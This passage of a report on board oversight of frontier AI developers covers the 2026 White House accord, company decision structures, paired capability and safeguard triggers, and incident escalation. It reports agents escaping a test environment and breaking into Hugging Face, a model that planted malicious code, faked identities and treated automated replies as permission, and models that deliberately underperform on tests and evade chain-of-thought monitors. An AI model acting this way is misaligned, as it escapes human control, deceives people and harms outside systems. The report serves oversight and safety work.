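On September 29, 2026, six American companies accepted a similar division of labour in a much shorter document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, but not Microsoft.

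The Accord describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models. In the first, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems found. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls.

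The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the internal and external auditors and the teams that run the controls, receives their reports, and ensures that the company deals with what they find. The last duty matters most because it requires the committee to follow each finding until it is closed, not just read the reports.

The Accord calls for an external auditor outright, which is stricter than the EU Code's request for external assurance "as appropriate". It is looser in other respects. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test and does not identify the auditors. The published accounts of the text also mention no equivalent of the Code's rule that the monitoring executive must not run research or product, so a company could probably staff the second layer from the team that built the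 first.

The AI Responsibility Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mondaq notes that it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that, on legislation, the Accord only suggests that writing the steps into law may make sense "over time". The law firm adds that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. It also warns that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

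The dates came two months later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays a White House statement on a December 3 meeting. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord. The committee commitment is the weakest of these, and a single meeting would satisfy it.

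A corporate group with several boards has to choose which one will form the committee. Google's models, for example, come from a subsidiary of Alphabet. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting. A committee of the parent's board has more power over budgets, but AI safety may be a small item on its agenda next to rockets or advertising.

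In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on November 16 that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this supports its commitments under the Accord. Not all of the work is assurance in the Code's sense. Goodfire's analysis, for instance, is closer to support because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

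### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI has three groups of people who might be called its board, one at each of three legal entities. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit public benefit corporation, meaning its charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. A subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is the legal provider of the models in the EU.

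OpenAI staff bring their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group whose recommendations inform the company's written justification that a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's framework covering California and the EU does not name the person who approves a release, but refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board may review and reverse the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of its process, describes decisions that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that the Safety and Security Committee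 oversees. If "may" is meant literally, some decisions never reach the advisory group, and the committee should know who chooses which ones do.

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it would also receive regular reports on models after release. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had addressed its safety concerns.

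The committee's powers became part of a settlement with two states in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an 18-month investigation and concessions to ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose and that safety has priority. Delaware's attorney general published more detailed terms the same day, under which the Foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company could otherwise go ahead. Its chair does not sit on the for-profit company's board but may attend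 board meetings.

The Delaware terms are stronger than those most boards have. An ordinary director who wants to hold back a profitable model has to weigh the cost to shareholders, and colleagues can argue that the cost is too high. The terms are meant to rule out that argument on questions of safety.

The committee's role in writing the rules is less clear. In 2024 OpenAI said that an integrated safety framework would be "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". Under the current OpenAI framework, staff and executives may propose changes, the legal department runs the process, and the company presents material updates to the committee and to the Irish board "for oversight". These are different documents, so the difference in wording does not prove that the committee lost a power. Still, presenting a change to directors gives them less control than asking for their approval, and a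 committee in this position should get written confirmation of whether its approval is required.

The directors of the Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They are close to the regulator and answer for the company that places the models on the market, but they are far from the training, and in most groups the parent company chooses its subsidiary's directors. They could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but it is harder to see how they could stop a training run in California that worried them. If the invented developer copied this arrangement, it should at least send both boards the same papers on the same day, so that neither learns of a problem from the other.

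In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee, giving the board a member who can judge the technical evidence for himself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called the figures subjective. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

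A director like this makes the board less dependent on the executives' staff. Christiano can ask how many attempts a test allowed, or whether the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, and he will recognise an evasive answer. But other members may defer to him. If one person supplies nearly all of a committee's technical judgment, the committee will share that person's blind spots and be unable to dispute test results after that person leaves.

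On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI's Foundation and its for-profit company over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

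Whatever the court decides, the case shows a limit of the committee's best-known power, the authority to halt a release. The agents ran on experimental models in a research environment, and nobody was asking to release them, so that authority would have done nothing at that stage. The invented developer should therefore write its committee's powers to cover training and internal use, so that they apply to models C and E. Directors still cannot use these powers over an event that the company has not noticed.

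The suit also bears on voluntary promises. California argues that OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards misled people. If that argument succeeds, a company that says it has carried out the Accord's four layers when it has not could face the same claim, even though the Accord itself is unenforceable. The complaint also quotes a warning about irreversible loss of control that appears word for word in Christiano's statement, attributing it to "current and former employees". A board that wants its directors to speak frankly will have to accept that opponents may quote them.

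### Anthropic and the other developers

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is answerable for carrying the policy out. In the 2025 versions, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, then shared it and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so anyone assessing the company should check whether the current text still divides responsibility this way.

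The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its main power is to elect directors. It does not vote on models. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could object and later change the board, which is a serious but slow remedy. OpenAI's committee can act faster. Under Anthropic's 2025 arrangement, though, directors were due to see a decision before it took effect, which gave them a chance to intervene.

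The other developers' 2025 frameworks gave directors less to do. Under Google DeepMind's February version, internal councils approved a response plan once a model came close to a dangerous capability. Microsoft's framework gave the decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates, and provided in general terms for internal audit and board oversight of the whole process. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI's August framework provided for "risk owners" but did not include a separate decision by directors. Meta declined to sign the EU Code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

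| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Who is only informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024 to 2026 documents) | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Safety and Security Committee and Irish board, on framework changes |
| Anthropic (2025 policy, since rewritten) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general powers | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
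| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Evaluation and safety teams | Internal councils | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Testing and review teams | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not specified | The board, through general oversight |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
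| xAI (August 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Where the directors' role is "not specified", they can still overrule an executive, because under Delaware law the board directs the company's business. But if the safety framework doesn't mention them, it is uncertain whether they will hear of a decision while they can still change it. The most explicit framework is also not proof of the best practice, since a company may do much more than it writes down.

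### Approving beforehand or reviewing afterwards

In all of these arrangements, executives or internal councils make the ordinary release decision, and the board's role is to intervene. A company could instead require the committee's approval before a release.

The main advantage of prior approval is that nothing is released if nobody acts. If model A's new version needs a vote, an executive who wants to release it must bring the file to the directors, and the release waits if the file is late or incomplete. If the directors review it only afterwards, the release goes ahead by default, and they have to find the problem, call a meeting and overrule colleagues who have already told customers. Even a committee with full power to reverse a release will often hesitate at that point. Model D's release cannot be reversed at all, because its weights are public.

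Approval takes up the committee's time, however. Suppose the invented developer makes 40 decisions a quarter that affect safety, counting new versions, new tools and wider access, and each committee member can give 30 hours. If they vote on everything, each decision gets 45 minutes, which is enough to read a summary and little else. A proper examination might take five hours, so they could examine only six decisions properly. A committee that votes on all 40 will rely on the executives' recommendation for most of them, and the executives will be able to say afterwards that the board approved.

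The number of approvals should therefore be small, and the best way to choose them is by how hard each decision would be to undo. The invented developer might require prior approval for any open-weight release, for giving model C new access to internal systems, and for continuing to train model E after it crosses a capability threshold. Routine updates to model B can go ahead under the chief risk officer's supervision, and the committee can examine a sample each quarter. The chief risk officer or internal audit should draw the sample, because the head of product would be tempted to pick the updates that look best.

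Major new versions of model A fall somewhere in between. The company could use a waiting period for these. The executives would decide, but the committee would receive the file five working days before the release, and any two members could hold the release for a full discussion. This is weaker than a vote because silence counts as consent, but it takes less of the directors' time and preserves their chance to object. The period should start only when the chief risk officer confirms that the file is complete. If it starts when the head of product sends a draft, the directors may spend most of the five days waiting for the test results.

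Neither method is fast enough for an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and a committee that met monthly would probably have missed it. Staff on duty need authority to stop a model by themselves, without first proving that it is dangerous. Only someone more senior should be able to restart it. False alarms will sometimes lose the company a day's work, but if it punishes the people who raise them, others will wait for more evidence before stopping a model.

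Prior approval also makes it harder for directors to judge a later failure impartially. If the committee approves model D and a serious flaw turns up in March, the same directors must judge whether the evidence they accepted in January was good enough, and they have a reason to conclude that it was. A committee that had only reviewed the executives' decision would find that decision easier to criticise. The invented developer can reduce this conflict by having internal audit take any failure of an approved model to the full board, with a director from outside the committee leading the discussion.

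## Setting triggers for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards

A committee that votes on only a few decisions each quarter depends on staff to tell it what else it needs to know. If managers judge each test result as it comes in, they will often decide that it isn't serious enough to report yet, especially close to a release date. Triggers let the company decide which results are serious enough before anyone knows whose project will be delayed. To write triggers, the company needs measures of how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work, and a rule connecting the two.

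### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a rule of this kind, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It starts from a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk a company commits not to exceed. Ideally this is a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as less than a 1% chance per year of a stated sum in damage. If the harm can't be quantified, the company can describe a scenario and limit its probability instead. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as the US aviation regulator does by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do, they ask developers to set and document their own.

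Few developers have clearly defined how much risk they will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks, and none scored as much as 25% for defining the developer's risk tolerance. If a company doesn't state its tolerance, the safeguards it is willing to pay for still imply one, but outsiders cannot tell what it is, and its directors may not know either.

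Nobody can directly observe the yearly probability of disaster, so the company needs measurable stand-ins. A *key risk indicator*, such as a model's success rate on a dangerous task, stands in for how much risk the model poses. A *key control indicator*, such as the share of attacks a safeguard stops, stands in for how well the safeguard works. Campos and colleagues pair the thresholds for the two, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A developer that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development until it can.

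Once a company has fixed any two of the tolerance, the capability and the control, the third follows. Suppose the invented developer's directors accept at most a 1% chance per year that a criminal group uses model A in an attack costing more than $500 million. Staff estimate a 20% chance per year that a capable group seriously tries, and a 25% chance that it would succeed with A's unrestricted help. If *b* is the chance that the group gets past A's safeguards:

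yearly risk = 0.20 × *b* × 0.25 = 0.05 × *b*

To keep the risk at or below 1%, *b* can be no more than 20%, so the safeguards must defeat at least 80% of such groups. If a new version of A raises the group's chance of success to 50%, the safeguards must defeat at least 90%. If the best safeguards anyone can build defeat 85%, the developer has to hold back any model that would give the group more than a one-in-three chance of success. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually limited by their safeguards in this way, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary. Users of model D can remove its safeguards, so *b* is close to 100% and the group's chance of success has to stay at or below 5%.

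Most safeguard tests do not measure *b*. If a filter blocks 95% of individual attempts, a group that tries 20 independent methods still has a 64% chance of getting past it at least once, so the filter is weaker against such groups than a safeguard that defeats 80% of them. Directors should ask whether a reported figure is the share of attempts blocked or the share of attackers stopped.

The estimates are the weakest part of the method. Campos and colleagues suggest taking them from structured surveys of experts, who could estimate, for example, which hacking tasks a model must be able to complete before it raises a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. They concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a control threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. The 20% and 25% above could each be wrong by a factor of three. Still, once staff have written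 these figures down, a director can dispute them more easily than a statement that the risk is "acceptable".

### From a pair of indicators to a trigger

The invented developer can read each pair of indicators as follows.

| Dangerous capability | Safeguard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below its threshold | On target | Routine monitoring |
| Below its threshold | Below target | No excess risk yet, but no protection ready if the capability grows |
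| Reached or not ruled out | On target | Risk within tolerance for as long as the safeguard holds |
| Reached or not ruled out | Below target | Risk above tolerance; work on the model stops unless the committee decides otherwise |

A model can also reach a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. Campos and colleagues recommend predicting a model's capabilities before its final training run, from the known relationship between computing power and performance, so that the safeguards are ready in time. Suppose staff expect model E to reach its cyber threshold in March, but the matching safeguards will not be ready until May. The committee should hear about this in January, even though neither indicator has crossed a threshold, because rescheduling the training will be cheaper then than in March.

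Escalation rules also need to cover missing results. If an overdue test triggers nothing, postponing the test becomes the easiest way to keep a finding from the board. The hypothetical developer therefore treats an overdue or failed test the same way as a result that can't rule out that a threshold has been crossed.

Finally, risk can rise while the model stays the same, because criminals adopt such models more widely or someone builds better tools around them. So at least one indicator for each kind of danger should track developments outside the company.

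### A graded list

The list below sorts findings into those executives handle alone, those they must report to the committee, and those the committee must decide on. It draws on the paired-indicator method and cases from 2026, but it is not a scheme published by any regulator or company.

| Signal | Management only | Committee informed | Committee decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dangerous capability | Rising, but tests rule out the threshold | Tests cannot rule out the threshold | Threshold reached, or still not ruled out when executives want to release the model or widen access |
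| Safeguard below target | Model clearly below its capability threshold; repair on schedule | Capability threshold reached or not ruled out; work stopped until repair | Repair overdue, or executives want to keep running the model meanwhile |
| Jump between generations | Less than double the predecessor's rate on a dangerous task | At least double, and unlikely to be chance | Model more capable than any on which staff have tested the safeguards, and executives want to deploy it |
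| Less readable reasoning | Small fall with a known cause | Monitors miss clearly more than before | The case for safety depends on monitors that the model can evade |
| Misalignment rating | New evidence, same rating and wording | Any rise, including in the qualifying words | Rating above what the safety framework allows, or a request for more access after a rise |
| Automation of AI research | AI does more of the work and people check it | Company can no longer show that it is well short of its threshold | Threshold reached or not ruled out, or a proposal to remove human approval from a step |

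When a decision belongs to the committee, the activity cannot proceed until the committee has made it. The chief risk officer can move any finding to a higher column but not to a lower one.

### A capability that nobody can rule out

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements,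 and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing.

On September 1, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. It was the first model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On the new test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

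If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, Astra would have spent those 25 days under controls meant for a less capable model. There was also some evidence against the Critical label. The outside evaluation *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An executive who wanted to avoid the label could have quoted the second finding and asked for more tests.

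OpenAI states in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This describes past practice, and a board would do better with a rule that requires staff to do the same for future models.

Suppose the invented developer tests whether model E can take over a hardened server unaided, with a threshold of 20%. E succeeds in 8 of 50 runs, or 16%, and the training team reports a result below the threshold. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would score 8 or lower in about 31% of such tests. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for proportions that works well with small samples, is:

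(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.16, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, this comes to (0.198 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.077, or about 8% to 29%. The threshold lies inside that range, so the test has not ruled it out, and the committee should hear about the result.

Staff can work out the rule for a 50-run test in advance. Four or fewer successes rule out a rate of 20%, 16 or more show that E has passed it, and anything from 5 to 15 is inconclusive. Even a model with a true rate of 10% would get an inconclusive result more than half the time. A larger test would give a more precise estimate. If E's rate stayed at 16%, about 385 runs would put the whole interval below 20%. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has published a tool that keeps running trials where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise enough. Until the larger test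 is complete, the developer should protect E as if it had crossed the threshold.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the 50 runs are really five attempts at each of ten tasks, the true uncertainty is probably greater than the formula gives. No interval accounts for capabilities of E that the testers failed to draw out.

### Safeguards that miss their targets

In its September announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate is a key control indicator, but the announcement gives no target, so a reader cannot tell whether 91.5% is enough. The rate also covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI adds filters and monitoring, and a board needs a figure for the whole set of safeguards as well as one for each layer.

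Safeguards also become weaker when people loosen them. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them later. Every developer will get complaints from paying customers about such interruptions. Suppose the target for model A's filter is to defeat 90% of attacking groups, and in February it defeats 93%. In March the head of product relaxes the filter to please security researchers, and the rate falls to 86%. Model A has already reached its capability threshold, so the risk is now above tolerance. The team should restore the old setting and report the lapse to the committee. If the head of product wants to keep the new setting until a better filter is ready, the committee has to decide whether to allow it.

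Lowering the target to 85% would be the quickest way to end a breach, so the hypothetical developer lets only the committee lower a target.

### Large jumps between generations

A big increase in a dangerous ability or behaviour deserves attention even when no threshold is near, because staff designed the safeguards and monitoring for the previous model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave OpenAI's models security tasks in a simulation and counted how often they attacked software outside the permitted scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. To get its code accepted, Astra invented identities and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

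AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra also often asked permission first, which the older models never did, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. The completion rate reflects both willingness and skill, since a less capable model may try an attack and fail. A rate more than four times the predecessor's still matters, but the committee would want to know whether willingness or skill had changed.

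OpenAI's own tests pointed in the opposite direction. When the models could break into surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the gap shrinks to a factor of two or three in realistic work settings. It argues that this fits a pattern of training away known failures while leaving their cause in place. That is one critic's reading, and the tests measured different things. But a committee that saw only the company's figures would have concluded that the new model was safer. When internal and outside tests show changes in opposite directions, the conflict should be reported to the committee.

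A later test shows how poorly even specialists predict these jumps. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is still about 76%.

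Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. So the result does not show that Astra could break into a well-defended company, though it suggests that a plan that assumed a steady rate of progress would have been wrong.

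### Less readable reasoning and rising misalignment ratings

Developers can monitor a model by checking its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this works less well on GPT-6 Astra than on Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

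This should reach a board even if the model behaves well, because the same monitors support several safety claims. OpenAI relied on chain-of-thought monitoring as one of its protections when it released a model with Critical cyber capability. Capability tests are also less trustworthy if a model can underperform unnoticed. If model E could do this, its 8 successes in 50 runs could understate its ability. OpenAI's governance framework already places the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in the middle of its three loss-of-control tiers, though it calls those tiers exploratory.

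The hypothetical developer could track how readable its models' reasoning is by having each new model attempt a fixed set of sabotage tasks and recording how many attempts its monitors catch. If the monitors catch 95% of model A's attempts but only 80% of its successor's, staff should tell the committee. They should also report any plan to adopt a training method that they expect to make reasoning harder to read, since the plan is much easier to change before the method is in use.

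Misalignment ratings are harder to turn into triggers because they are verbal judgements. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also says "very low", and thezvi's newsletter post on that card, *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the qualification "higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". A trigger based on the label alone would have missed the increase in risk that Anthropic reported, because the label stayed the same.

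A change in the label from "very low" to "low" should always go to the committee, with an explanation of the cause. Anthropic's assessment concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act on their own and conceal it. A company can therefore raise the risk without changing the model, by using it more. If executives give model C access to three more internal systems, its rating may need to go up the day that access begins.

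### Automation of the company's own research

An AI system that speeds up AI research brings every other threshold closer. If research ran twice as fast, a committee that meets quarterly would face, between meetings, as much progress as it used to see in six months, and safeguards that take four months to build might arrive after the capability they were meant to cover.

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. It gave two grounds. The company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI, and the model was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. A doubling can in principle be measured, although that requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI. "Close to" has no numerical definition, and the people who judge it work for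 Anthropic, which benefits if the threshold is not crossed.

A board can ask for simpler measures alongside such a judgement. The invented developer might count how many changes to model E's training code went in without a person reading them, or how many experiments an AI system both chose and ran. A sharp rise in either shows that fewer people are able to notice a mistake, though it does not prove that research has sped up. When executives propose removing a human approval step, they will usually do so simply to save time, so under the graded list any such proposal goes to the committee whatever the other measures show.

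### Too many alarms

The company now has a great many indicators, and some will raise an alarm by chance. Suppose the invented developer tracks 24 indicators for each of its five models, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a review cycle:

5 × 24 × 0.05 = 6 expected false alarms per cycle

If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. In practice they are not independent, because the models share filters and test environments. The average is still six, but the false alarms would cluster, so some cycles would be quiet and others would have a dozen or more. Directors who receive an average of six false alarms a quarter will probably stop reading them carefully.

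For most indicators, repeating the test is a better remedy for false alarms than making every indicator less sensitive. To bring the chance of any false alarm down to 5%, each of the 120 indicators would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04%, and staff would then miss many real breaches. If an alarm instead counts only after a second independent test confirms it, the false-alarm rate for each indicator falls to 0.25%, but a test that catches 80% of real breaches would then catch only 64%.

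The invented developer could therefore require a confirming retest before reporting any of the 20 less serious indicators on each model, but report the other four at once and retest afterwards. Across five models, the four serious indicators produce about one false alarm per cycle and the rest about one every four cycles, which a committee can manage. A small test of a model near its threshold, like model E's, will set off its trigger more than 5% of the time, but in that case staff accurately report only that they do not yet know which side of the threshold the model is on.

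Directors can use the same arithmetic to check on their staff. If 20 serious indicators each have a 5% false-alarm rate and are independent, the chance of four cycles in a row without an alarm is under 2%. A committee that has heard of no alarms for a year should ask whether someone has judged them not worth passing on.

### Fixed thresholds and the case for judgement

It is fair to call fixed thresholds arbitrary. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of them, but the model would have been about as dangerous if it had scored 0.798.

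Thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic's threshold on a test of virology questions with images is the average expert score of 0.221. Opus 5 scored 0.59, but its predecessors had also passed the threshold, so passing it again provided no new information. Astra got a perfect score on the public exploit test, so the test could not measure any further progress, and Zero Energy lasted less than a year.

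A company that uses judgement can also consider evidence that no threshold covers. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 less capable of helping to create novel weapons, partly because of a small experiment that was closer to real work. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and nothing on its second, after getting stuck checking its own work.

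Outsiders cannot easily check such a judgement. This one rested partly on three runs, and thezvi finds it unconvincing because a sensible user would have stepped in rather than let the model sit idle for eight hours. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have given three runs the same weight if they had made the model look more dangerous. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, makes a related complaint about the card for that earlier model. It argues that Anthropic raised a threshold by rewording it and called the change a clarification, so a model that falls short of the new threshold may still have reached the old one.

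Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks across the industry qualify important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and do not make clear who has the final say. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The study scores documents, and a company may behave better than its documents require. The wording still matters, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a violation will be hard to prove if the company promised only to use its judgement.

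A board can get most of the benefits of both fixed rules and discretion by fixing the trigger and leaving the response open. If model E crosses its threshold on a test that every expert considers obsolete, the finding still goes to the committee. The experts attach their objection, and the committee may well agree and let the work continue. The review takes perhaps twenty minutes of the directors' time and leaves a record of who decided and why.

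Thresholds will still need to change, and the invented developer allows this on two conditions. Staff must propose the change before they see the next model's results, and for one full cycle they must report every model against both the old and new thresholds. If E crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the directors will see that the revision changed the outcome and can ask the staff who proposed it to justify it.

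## Choosing which incidents and warning signs go to the board, and how fast

Staff know when a dangerous-capability test will finish and can plan when to report the result, but incidents come without notice, and the people who see one first usually see only part of it. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its internal research network. On-call staff traced the scan to AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face. A company needs rules for what on-call staff should escalate before they know how serious an incident is.

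### Three levels of urgency

A *serious incident* is an event involving a model that caused severe harm as the applicable law defines it, and a *near miss* is one that could have caused such harm but did not. An *unauthorised model action* is anything a model does against its instructions or access rules, whether or not it does damage. *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026) advises boards to set clear, written escalation thresholds so that staff do not overlook AI failures that are hard to classify. The invented developer sorts events into three levels, named for when directors hear about them.

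| Level | Serious incidents | Near misses | Unauthorised model actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate: committee chair within 12 hours of the first alert | All, including any that staff reasonably suspect | Not yet contained, or the second in 90 days with the same cause | Model entered an outside system, used someone else's credentials, or did things staff cannot reconstruct |
| Next meeting: written account to the committee | None | Contained, and the first of its kind | Model got past an internal security control or hid what it did |
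| Summary: counts and examples every quarter | None | None | Model broke an instruction but no security control, and could not plausibly have caused severe harm |

Staff assign the more urgent level when an event fits two levels or when they cannot classify it within four hours. If an unauthorised action breaks a security control through the same weakness twice within 90 days, the second event becomes immediate. Anyone on duty can raise an event's level, but only the chair can lower it from immediate, because by then a director has heard about it.

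The limit is twelve hours, half of what Boeing's later procedures allowed, because agents work quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the agents went from running code in a single server process to administrator-level access across several computing clusters in under 13 hours.

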